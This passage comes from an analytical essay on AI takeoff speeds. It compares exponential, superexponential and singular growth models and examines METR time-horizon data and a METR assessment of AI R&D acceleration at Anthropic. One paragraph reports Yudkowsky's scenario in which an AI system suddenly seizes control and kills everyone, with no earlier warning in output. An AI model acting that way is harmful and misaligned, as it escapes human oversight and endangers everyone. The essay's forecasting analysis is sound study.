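| Jump from 4.3% to 45% | Yes | Never reaches 69% | No | No verdict |
| Jump from 4.3% to 100% | Yes | 0 | No | Fast |
| Steady climb from 4.3% to 100% over ten years | No jump | 6.2 | No | Slow |
| Double exponential from the earlier table | No | 45 | No | Slow |
| y' = a·y^(1+φ), φ = 0.1 | No | 86 | Yes | Slow |
| Hyperbola, φ = 1 | No | 8.6 | Yes | Slow |
| y' = a·y^(1+φ), φ = 3 | No | 2.9 | Yes | Fast |

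Among the three curves that reach infinity, the longest warning time is thirty times the shortest. On the curve with φ = 0.1, people would have almost twice as long to react as on the double exponential, which never reaches infinity.

### Christiano's test

Takeoff is AI's rise from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), Christiano proposed in 2018 that takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on.

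The hyperbola y = 1/(a(t* − t)) counts as a slow takeoff by this test. Its output doubles whenever the time left until t* halves, so the four-year doubling runs from eight to four years before t*, and the one-year doubling from two years to one year before. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins. Output still becomes infinite only four years after the four-year doubling ends.

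For other values of φ, the gap between the two doublings is (4 − 2^φ)/(2^φ − 1) years. It is 41 years at φ = 0.1, 6.2 years at φ = 0.5 and zero at φ = 2. When φ is above 2, each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before, so the curve counts as a fast takeoff even though it has no break. The test therefore measures how steeply doubling times fall, which is related to whether the trend breaks but is not the same.

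The four-year and one-year version of the test cannot classify some faster exponentials. For example, an economy that jumps to Hanson's 18-month doublings never doubles in one year. The eight-year and two-year version classifies this takeoff as fast. If growth jumps from 4.3% to 45%, output soon doubles within two years, but it grew by only about 41% in the eight years before the jump.

The name also causes confusion. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff could be moderate by that definition. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* warns that readers will take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is further off, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead. These words seem better, though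 a curve with φ = 3 is smooth in the ordinary sense and still fails the test.

#### Whether output would show what AI can do

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about whether world output, which the test uses, would track the effects of AI. Christiano argues that somebody will build a slightly worse system before anybody builds an extremely capable one, and that this system would speed up growth almost as much. Yudkowsky replies that a system with most of the technology need not have most of the effect. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. Christiano considers this a weak analogy, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make each system as useful as they can.

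Yudkowsky also expects regulation and slow institutions to keep output near its trend. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval and distribution account for nearly all the delay. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5% a year until an AI system kills everyone within seconds, with no earlier acceleration in output to serve as a warning.

Growth models cannot settle this dispute, because they describe machines doing people's work and don't cover machines seizing control. They do support a weaker version of Yudkowsky's point, that output could lag behind what AI can do. When tasks are gross complements, AI could become superhuman at all cognitive work and raise output by only about a fifth at first, as in Jones and Tonetti's calculation.

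### Abrupt changes in the past

The main historical case for a break between exponentials comes from Hanson, whose essay for IEEE Spectrum divides human history into three eras, each with a roughly steady doubling time. For hunter-gatherers, the doubling time is that of the population, which rose from about 10,000 to four million over two million years.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Time the switch took |
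|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold | A few thousand years |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold | A few centuries |

Each switch took less time than one doubling in the era before it. If the next switch followed the same pattern, it would take less than 15 years and growth would become 60 to 250 times as fast. The essay says the world economy would then double in a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives doubling times of about three months and three weeks, respectively.

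Hanson also estimates how much warning people would have. If the switch were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the growth rates involved, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of growth first noticeably departing from its normal fluctuations. Within two more years, the economy might grow a millionfold. A switch like the one to farming would be even more sudden.

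All this is based on two transitions, and there is little evidence for the earlier one. Hanson also argues that another transition may be overdue, because the hunting era contained nine doublings, farming seven and industry ten so far. But he gives no reason why eras should contain similar numbers of doublings.

The Industrial Revolution does not count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. AI Impacts checked estimates of gross world product for every case in which output doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled in four times as many. It found two:

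- Between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, output doubled in 6,000 years. It had probably never doubled in 24,000 years before, though records for this period are sparse.
- Between 4,000 BC and 3,000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000.

The 300 years after 1300 came close, because output doubled in that time but not in the 1,200 years before it. However, output did double in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and part of the growth after 1300 followed a decline.

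Christiano's essay *Hyperbolic growth* shows why the Industrial Revolution counts as slow. It lists doublings of world output since the year 0 that took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. None took less than a third as long as the one before. The change from farming to industry was quick compared with a 900-year doubling time, but the economy still went through several doublings of intermediate length. Hanson and Christiano can both be right about how sudden the change was because they measure suddenness differently.

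*Hyperbolic growth* suggests that future doublings might take 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, then six months, with no break between them. In its example, the ten-year doubling runs from 2025 to 2035, which would require growth of about 7% a year, more than twice the current rate. Christiano says he has little idea whether the sequence would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075, so today's slower growth is not much evidence against the pattern.

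Past growth could also have been a series of jumps instead of one accelerating curve. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* presents a "phase transition" as a plausible account of the Industrial Revolution, but choosing between the two readings depends on statistical fits to uncertain data.

#### Smaller jumps

J. Storrs Hall finds Hanson's predicted jump hard to believe. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, he points out that a series of equally large jumps would lead to infinity. For example, if every era lasts ten doublings and each jump makes growth 60 times as fast, the next era lasts two and a half years, the one after it 15 days, and the one after that six hours. Infinitely many eras fit into little more than two and a half years, so a chain of ordinary exponentials can reach infinity in finite time, with a sharp break at the start of each.

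Hall therefore assumes that the jumps get smaller. The jump to industry was about a quarter the size of the jump to farming, so the next might be about 15-fold, which would cut the doubling time from 15 years to one. A one-year doubling time happens to match the pace of progress in computing. Hall expects the shift to take around a decade, much like the ten-year climb in the first table, which is slow by Christiano's test. But two jumps are no better evidence for a declining pattern than for a constant one.

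Hall also argues that positive feedback produces exponentials, not infinities, and gives the example of a nuclear explosion. This is true of a chain reaction, in which every round multiplies the number of neutrons by about the same factor and takes about the same time. It is not true of all feedback, because growth can reach infinity in a finite time if the rounds keep getting shorter.

### How quickly machines replace people

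When growth shifts from one constant rate to another, the takeoff can be slow or fast depending on how long the shift takes. If the growth rate rises linearly from 4.3% to 100% a year, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test if the rise takes more than about 3.7 years, and fast if it takes less. For a rise to 45%, the threshold is about 5.4 years under the version of the test that compares eight-year and two-year doublings.

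Davidson gives odds for how long the replacement of people might take. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures how long AI takes to advance from easily handling a fifth of cognitive tasks to easily handling all of them. If AI reaches the second level by 2100, Davidson's probabilities are roughly

- 10% that this takes less than three months
- 25% that it takes less than a year
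- 50% that it takes less than three years
- 80% that it takes less than ten years.

Davidson says these numbers are still changing and not robust. They also describe what AI could do, and firms might take longer to use it. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down.

Steady automation can lead to a very uneven rise in growth. In Zeira's model, with technology improving by 1% a year, long-run growth is 1% divided by the share of tasks that people still do. If the share of tasks done by machines rose steadily from 20% to 100% over three years, this rate would start at 1.25% and pass 10% only in the last four and a half months. If tasks are gross complements, even more of the effect depends on automating the last few tasks.

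Actual growth would lag behind, because the economy has to build the machines. By the earlier estimates for fully automated industry, an economy that reinvests a quarter of its output would grow at about 14% a year and double every five years. Even if machines replaced everyone overnight, this economy would not double in four years, let alone one. The growth rate would depart from its trend immediately, but large effects would take a decade or more to build up. Reinvesting half of output would cut the doubling time to a little over two years.

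Machines also have to replace labour broadly to cause a sudden transition. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson argues that a technology can cause extremely rapid growth only if it greatly raises the return on the worst investment that people still expect to make. Very high returns in one industry are not enough, because most investment would still go elsewhere at ordinary returns. In a later essay, Hanson notes that farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each account for only a small share of rich economies, while wages make up about two thirds of income. A general substitute for labour could therefore cause a jump in growth that a breakthrough in any one of those industries could not.

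### The phases of an explosion in AI research

Ord expects AI research to go through a four-phase transition if each round of improvement multiplies capability by a constant factor and rounds cannot become arbitrarily short. The next table illustrates the phases with invented numbers. Human researchers double capability every 12 months. Once AI begins to help, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, until the doubling time reaches its minimum of about one month.

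| Phase | Time per doubling | Length of phase | Rise in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | 12 months | Until AI starts to help | Twofold a year |
| Transitional acceleration | Falls from 12 months to about one | 9.2 years | 17-millionfold in total |
| Machine-speed exponential | One month | Until capability nears its ceiling | About 4,000-fold a year |
| Levelling off | Lengthens again | Open-ended | Approaches the ceiling |

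During the climb, the pace of progress doubles after about five years, again after another two and a half, and again after another 15 months. Without the one-month limit, capability would become infinite at the end of year ten. A model that predicts this would describe 24 doublings correctly, then become inaccurate less than a year before the predicted date.

In this example, progress speeds up over a long period, with no sudden break. If each doubling instead took half as long as the one before, progress would reach machine speed in less than two years, after only a 16-fold rise in capability. A shorter run-up makes the transition more abrupt and leaves much more of the total progress to happen at machine speed.

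Capability may reach the ceiling too early for all four phases to occur. The low end of Davidson and Houlden's range for the limits of software allows only about 20 doublings, so in this example capability would reach the ceiling during the climb and never grow at full machine speed. At the high end, about 29 doublings would remain after the climb, which would take less than two and a half years at one a month.

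Ord lists several possible sources of such a ceiling, including silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data and the energy of a single star. An explosion could therefore end far below the highest physically possible intelligence. Ord also expects the approach to machine speed to be gradual. Towards the end, the growth rate would still be rising, but by less each year, and a simple superexponential curve would no longer fit.

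The climb is the short upward curve between two exponentials that Hall described in the earlier Foresight Institute essay. The essay also gives another cause of this shape, which is that AI becomes useful enough to attract mainstream investors and their money speeds up progress. Hall warns that superexponential growth in financial markets usually indicates a bubble rather than a shift to a faster exponential. A rising growth rate in AI could therefore come from increased spending, with little or none of it due to AI improving itself, and it would stop rising if spending stopped rising.

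### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) takes the hypothesis to require a sustained period of accelerating growth in machine intelligence, which ends with machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it.

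- Good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Growth runs into physical limits, such as the heat that dense computer chips produce.
- Intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

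Thorstad argues that the best-known defences do not meet this burden. The philosopher David Chalmers compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person to support the claim that smarter designers build proportionally smarter machines. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and is no evidence of whether the relation would hold over many rounds of improvement. Bostrom expects improving AI to become easier at certain points, for example just after somebody first simulates a human brain on a computer. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but sees no reason why they would last.

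The objection that ideas get harder to find is weaker than it looks. One of Thorstad's main examples is the falling productivity of semiconductor research, but Trammell and Korinek use the same case to estimate returns to research of about 5, well above the threshold for singular growth. Whether the growing difficulty of finding ideas prevents singular growth depends on how quickly that difficulty increases.

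The comparison between computing power and performance depends on the scale used. Ord points out that the Elo system, used for chess ratings, is logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad asked for measures that show consistent exponential growth, and Ord cites one, METR's estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete. But Ord cautions that an infinite result on that measure would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks tested, and might not cover abilities such as creativity or learning on the job.

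Taking logarithms cannot remove an infinity, because if either a quantity or its logarithm becomes infinite at some date, the other does too. But it can turn superexponential growth into exponential or slower growth, so Thorstad's demand for a clear definition of intelligence remains reasonable. Thorstad notes that if intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

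Thorstad also argues that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years if intelligence doubles every two years. But the time depends entirely on the rate, and with monthly doublings, as in the machine-speed phase above, the same increase takes ten months. Thorstad separates the intelligence explosion hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which are contentious but merit serious consideration. The objection is therefore not aimed at faster exponential growth that results from replacing workers.

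*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* partly accepts the recent criticism from philosophers. It considers the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI systems within a short time in ways that affect their safety.

Thorstad's own example of a bottleneck allows for such a change. If nine tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. That rules out growth reaching infinity and any lasting acceleration. Ord ends with this case, in which AI makes research ten times as fast but changes nothing else about its path. Each year would then bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade, while safety research, company decisions and new laws might take as long as they do now.

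## Telling the two kinds apart in data

A growth rate that jumps once and one that rises steadily can produce almost the same numbers for years. Suppose a quantity's doubling time starts at seven months and falls to 3.5 months over three years as its growth rate rises steadily. The quantity grows about 210-fold in that time. On a logarithmic plot, two straight lines that meet at the halfway point follow the curve to within 6%. If the acceleration continues, the curve is 1.7 times as high as the second line, extended, after one more year and 4.2 times as high after two. Analysts whose measurements could be off by a factor of two would therefore need more than a year of extra data to tell the two patterns apart.

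The long-run type of growth is harder still to establish. Ord argues that measurements over a limited range cannot settle it, because strong growth at levels not yet reached could make up for weak growth now, or the reverse. Near the dividing line, tiny differences in the equation determine which type of growth occurs, and measurements of AI capability are rough.

### Population and output over the long run

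The longest record is of world population. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer found that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Kremer explains this with the loop Davidson also describes, in which more people have more ideas and those ideas help feed more people. In the model, technology's growth rate is proportional to population. If land is fixed and labour's exponent in food production is 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. The population's growth rate is then also proportional to its size, so P' = a·P², and population follows a hyperbola.

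Kremer also compared regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. This supports the idea that larger populations produce more technology, without relying on the shape of a fitted curve.

David Roodman fitted a similar equation to gross world product since 10,000 BC in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He added random shocks, so the model gives a range of dates when output would become infinite, with a median of 2047.

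Both fits overpredict recent growth. In 1960 there were about three billion people, and the population was growing by nearly 2% a year. If the growth rate had stayed proportional to population, today's eight billion would be growing by about 5% a year, but the actual rate is below 1%. An output curve that reaches infinity in 2047 should now be growing by about 5% a year if φ is 1, and by about 10% if φ is 0.5, which is close to Roodman's estimate of φ. World output was growing by about 5% a year in the 1960s and is now growing by about 3%.

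A series of exponentials, such as Hanson's three eras, fits a period of steady growth more easily than a hyperbola does. But the hyperbola is known to have failed because falling birth rates broke the loop that Kremer described. The two accounts disagree most about the centuries between the great transitions. A hyperbola implies that growth was already speeding up in the ancient world, whereas separate eras imply a constant growth rate for thousands of years. Population estimates for that period are too rough and too widely spaced to show which account is right.

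### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (Nordhaus 2017; first released in 2015 and published in a journal in 2021) looked for early signs of acceleration in US economic statistics. It starts from the fall in the cost of a standard computation, which averaged 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Whether this fall matters for the whole economy depends on how easily information can replace other goods in what people buy and other inputs in what firms produce.

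For consumers, Nordhaus imagines an economy with two sectors, information and handicrafts. The table shows how fast total consumption grows if productivity rises by 20% a year in information and 1% in handicrafts, and people start by spending 5% of their money on information.

| Elasticity of substitution | Start | After 20 years | After 40 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1% |
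| 1.5 | 2% | 6% | 14% | 20% |

In Nordhaus's model, if the elasticity of substitution between information and other goods is 1.5, people spend a growing share of their money on information, and the growth rate rises sevenfold in 40 years. Growth would look superexponential for most of that time, but the economy is slowly moving to a faster exponential. The growth rate rises without limit only if information can also readily replace other inputs in production.

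Nordhaus tested the consumer side with data on 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012. Spending tended to grow more slowly on goods whose relative prices were falling, which implies an elasticity below one. This is evidence against acceleration but does not rule it out. As Nordhaus notes, a single category with rapidly falling prices could eventually account for all spending, and an average across 89 categories might not reveal it.

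If information equipment could readily replace other inputs in production, productivity growth, capital's share of income and information equipment's share of the capital stock should all rise. Nordhaus found that both shares had risen but productivity growth had not, and concluded that the singularity is not near. Jones and Tonetti's more recent figures, which run to 2023, also show a higher capital share and no faster growth.

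These tests are better at detecting substitution than at showing which kind of growth it will cause. In the AK model, capital's share of income also rises towards 100%, while growth settles at a constant rate. The two kinds can be told apart only later, after the shares have stopped moving, by whether the growth rate keeps rising. The data also cover only the computers of their time, so they cannot show how well later AI systems might replace people.

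### METR's time horizons

The best-known record of AI progress is METR's series of time horizons. METR has skilled people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people need. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the agent should succeed half the time at tasks that take people two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

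Later models have improved faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three periods, using both the original tasks and a larger set.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time shrinks from row to row. Continuous acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a single switch to a faster exponential in 2024, because all three periods end at the same time and the longer ones would mix slow years with fast ones. The trend also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. With the larger set, the estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend between them steeper.

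*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, favours a single break in the trend. It describes time horizons growing about tenfold a year for models released in 2024 and 2025, twice as fast on a logarithmic scale as the original trend. The post also considers a return to the old seven-month doubling time by the end of 2026. As a check, it notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024.

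Comparing separate periods is more informative than comparing overlapping ones. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. These figures suggest gradual acceleration, but they are hard to reconcile with METR's later estimate of 109 days for the whole period since 2024 on the original tasks. The estimated doubling time therefore depends heavily on which models an analyst includes and how they fit the trend line.

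Growth also appears to accelerate when measured between individual models. In METR's newer figures, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The doubling time averaged about 175 days over the first interval and 113 days over the second. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, which would mean a doubling time of 65 days.

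However, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the figure for Opus 4.5 were exact, the doubling time could be as short as three weeks, or there could have been no improvement. The latest doubling time would be the most useful for telling the two kinds of growth apart, but it is also the least certain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

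Averages over long periods are more dependable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The estimated doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

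#### Is the acceleration real?

Equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to re-estimate how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

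The leading models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 may come from the scale. The same effect should have slowed the horizon's growth once models reached harder tasks, but the horizon kept growing at least as fast. This makes the acceleration in 2025 harder to attribute to the scale.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easier to train AI systems by rewarding correct answers. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before step-by-step reasoning models appeared, too little to detect a break reliably. A new training method that works well in some fields would shift progress in those fields to a faster exponential, even if AI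 systems were not improving themselves.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

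### A doubled pace at Anthropic

Time horizons measure what AI systems can do, but not whether they are speeding up AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examines this directly. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed researchers and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main figures.

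- Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.
- On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- When METR includes models from all developers, the figure is 1.4.
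- AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though METR is very unsure of this.

The public evidence is incomplete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

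The forum commenter dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. Points gained per year therefore work like a growth rate, and METR's result means that this rate has roughly doubled. The next table shows five paths on which progress averaged 1 between March 2024 and October 2025 and 1.9 over the following year, but which differ after that.

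| Path | Type of growth | Average pace, year to October 2027 | Average pace, year to October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large gain, then the old pace | Exponential | 1 | 1 |
| Jump to a higher pace in October 2025 | Faster exponential | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Pace rises by the same amount every year | Superexponential, always finite | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pace rises by the same percentage every year | Double exponential | 3.2 | 5.3 |
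| Pace follows a hyperbola | Singular | Infinite by about September 2027 | |

A single comparison provides only weak support for the hyperbolic date. The same calculation gives late 2028 at the lower end of METR's confidence interval and early 2027 at the upper end.

METR's estimate of AI's contribution is also consistent with both kinds of growth. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without it would be about 1.18, so AI has made progress 1.6 times as fast. With staff and chips growing steadily, a feedback loop with a strength of 0.38 would eventually produce this gain, after which the pace would stay constant. That strength is well below the threshold of one at which Cunningham and colleagues expect self-sustaining acceleration. But a loop stronger than one would also produce a 1.6-fold gain at some point as progress accelerated.

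#### One jump, or several?

The first path in the table had supporters before METR published its report. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above earlier models. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that this jump could be temporary if it came from an unusually large amount of training computation, because later models would improve more slowly as computation returned to its trend.

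Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could be read as a single step at Mythos with no change in the underlying pace. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they kept improving quickly after the step. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump combined with a steeper slope is still possible. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay thinks the pace was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one. If so, the data form several straight lines, each steeper than the last, which would be a sign of superexponential growth. dprkay also warns that the error bars are so wide that the whole pattern could be noise.

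The best case for continued acceleration comes from combining this result with the earlier one. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, at about the time the pace of progress on the Epoch index doubled. If both changes are real, the pace has doubled twice in less than three years, which a single break cannot explain. But the earlier change is for leading models in general, while the later one is for a single company. The second increase is only 1.4-fold when all developers are included. Two unrelated improvements, such as a new training method followed by help from AI, could also produce two increases without leading to a third.

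### How the choice of measure changes the curve

The same progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on another, as with chess ratings. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. A small gain in a test score can be a large gain in capability, or the reverse.

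Ord cautions that a time horizon can also become infinite merely because errors disappear. Suppose an AI agent is equally likely to fail at any point in a task, at a rate of 10% per hour of human work. Its chance of finishing falls to one half after 0.693/0.1 = 6.9 hours of human work, so that is its 50% time horizon.

If better training reduces the failure rate by the same amount every year until it reaches zero after five years, the horizon doubles to 13.9 hours after two and a half years, doubles again after another 15 months, and becomes infinite at the end of year five. This growth is hyperbolic, although the only change is that reliability on one kind of task has risen to 100%. If the failure rate instead halves every year, the horizon doubles every year and growth is exponential. A hyperbolic trend in time horizons could therefore reflect a linear fall in the failure rate.

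Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, because it disappears when they choose a different measure. Ord doubts that infinite time horizons would cause rapid self-improvement, because a time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, not how quickly it works.

Progress on tests may also differ from progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's series with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's horizon on real work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. A constant gap would shift the curve without changing its slope, so it would matter little for the type of growth, but a widening gap means that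 the growth rate is lower on real work.

Adding together series that grow at different constant rates can also create acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising.

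A simple example reproduces most of this pattern. If a company with 90% of revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and one with 10% grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, then 5.1-fold, 6.6-fold and 8.2-fold. The total's growth rate rises even though each company's stays constant. It levels off near tenfold a year, so the total is moving to a faster exponential. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing at its old rate once it accounts for most of the revenue.

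### Measurements that could separate them

Successive doubling times are the simplest evidence, provided they are measured over separate periods and for the same tasks and developers. On a faster exponential, they stop shrinking after the transition. On a superexponential curve that follows y' = a·y^(1+φ), they keep shrinking, and the doubling time halves every 1/φ doublings. That is fewer than three doublings with φ = 0.39, the value Li and colleagues use for AI software, but ten with φ = 0.1, during which capability rises about a thousandfold.

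Small values of φ are therefore very hard to detect. At φ = 0.1, the time taken by each doubling differs from the last by 7%. A single change in METR's set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 by 21%, three times as much.

Data on generation times, meaning how long each round of improvement takes, would help to explain why doubling times were falling. A developer can speed up progress by shortening the rounds or by making larger gains in each one. If the rounds are already close to the minimum time needed to train and test a model, only larger gains per round can sustain the acceleration. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training on problems whose answers can be checked automatically.

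Neither measurement shows whether AI is causing the acceleration, because companies have been adding people and computing power at the same time. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on AI capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. Among OpenAI researchers, daily spending on AI use near the top of the range seems to have doubled in about five weeks in the summer of 2026, to $7,500, which may be calculated at list prices. If progress depends on increases of this size, it will slow when companies can no longer afford them.

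Measuring progress with inputs held fixed would be a more direct test. A company could give similar teams the same staffing and computing power, but let some use its newest AI systems and others the previous generation. Each comparison would show how much one generation of AI speeds up research. With fixed inputs, growth could keep accelerating only if these gains stayed large enough across generations to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.
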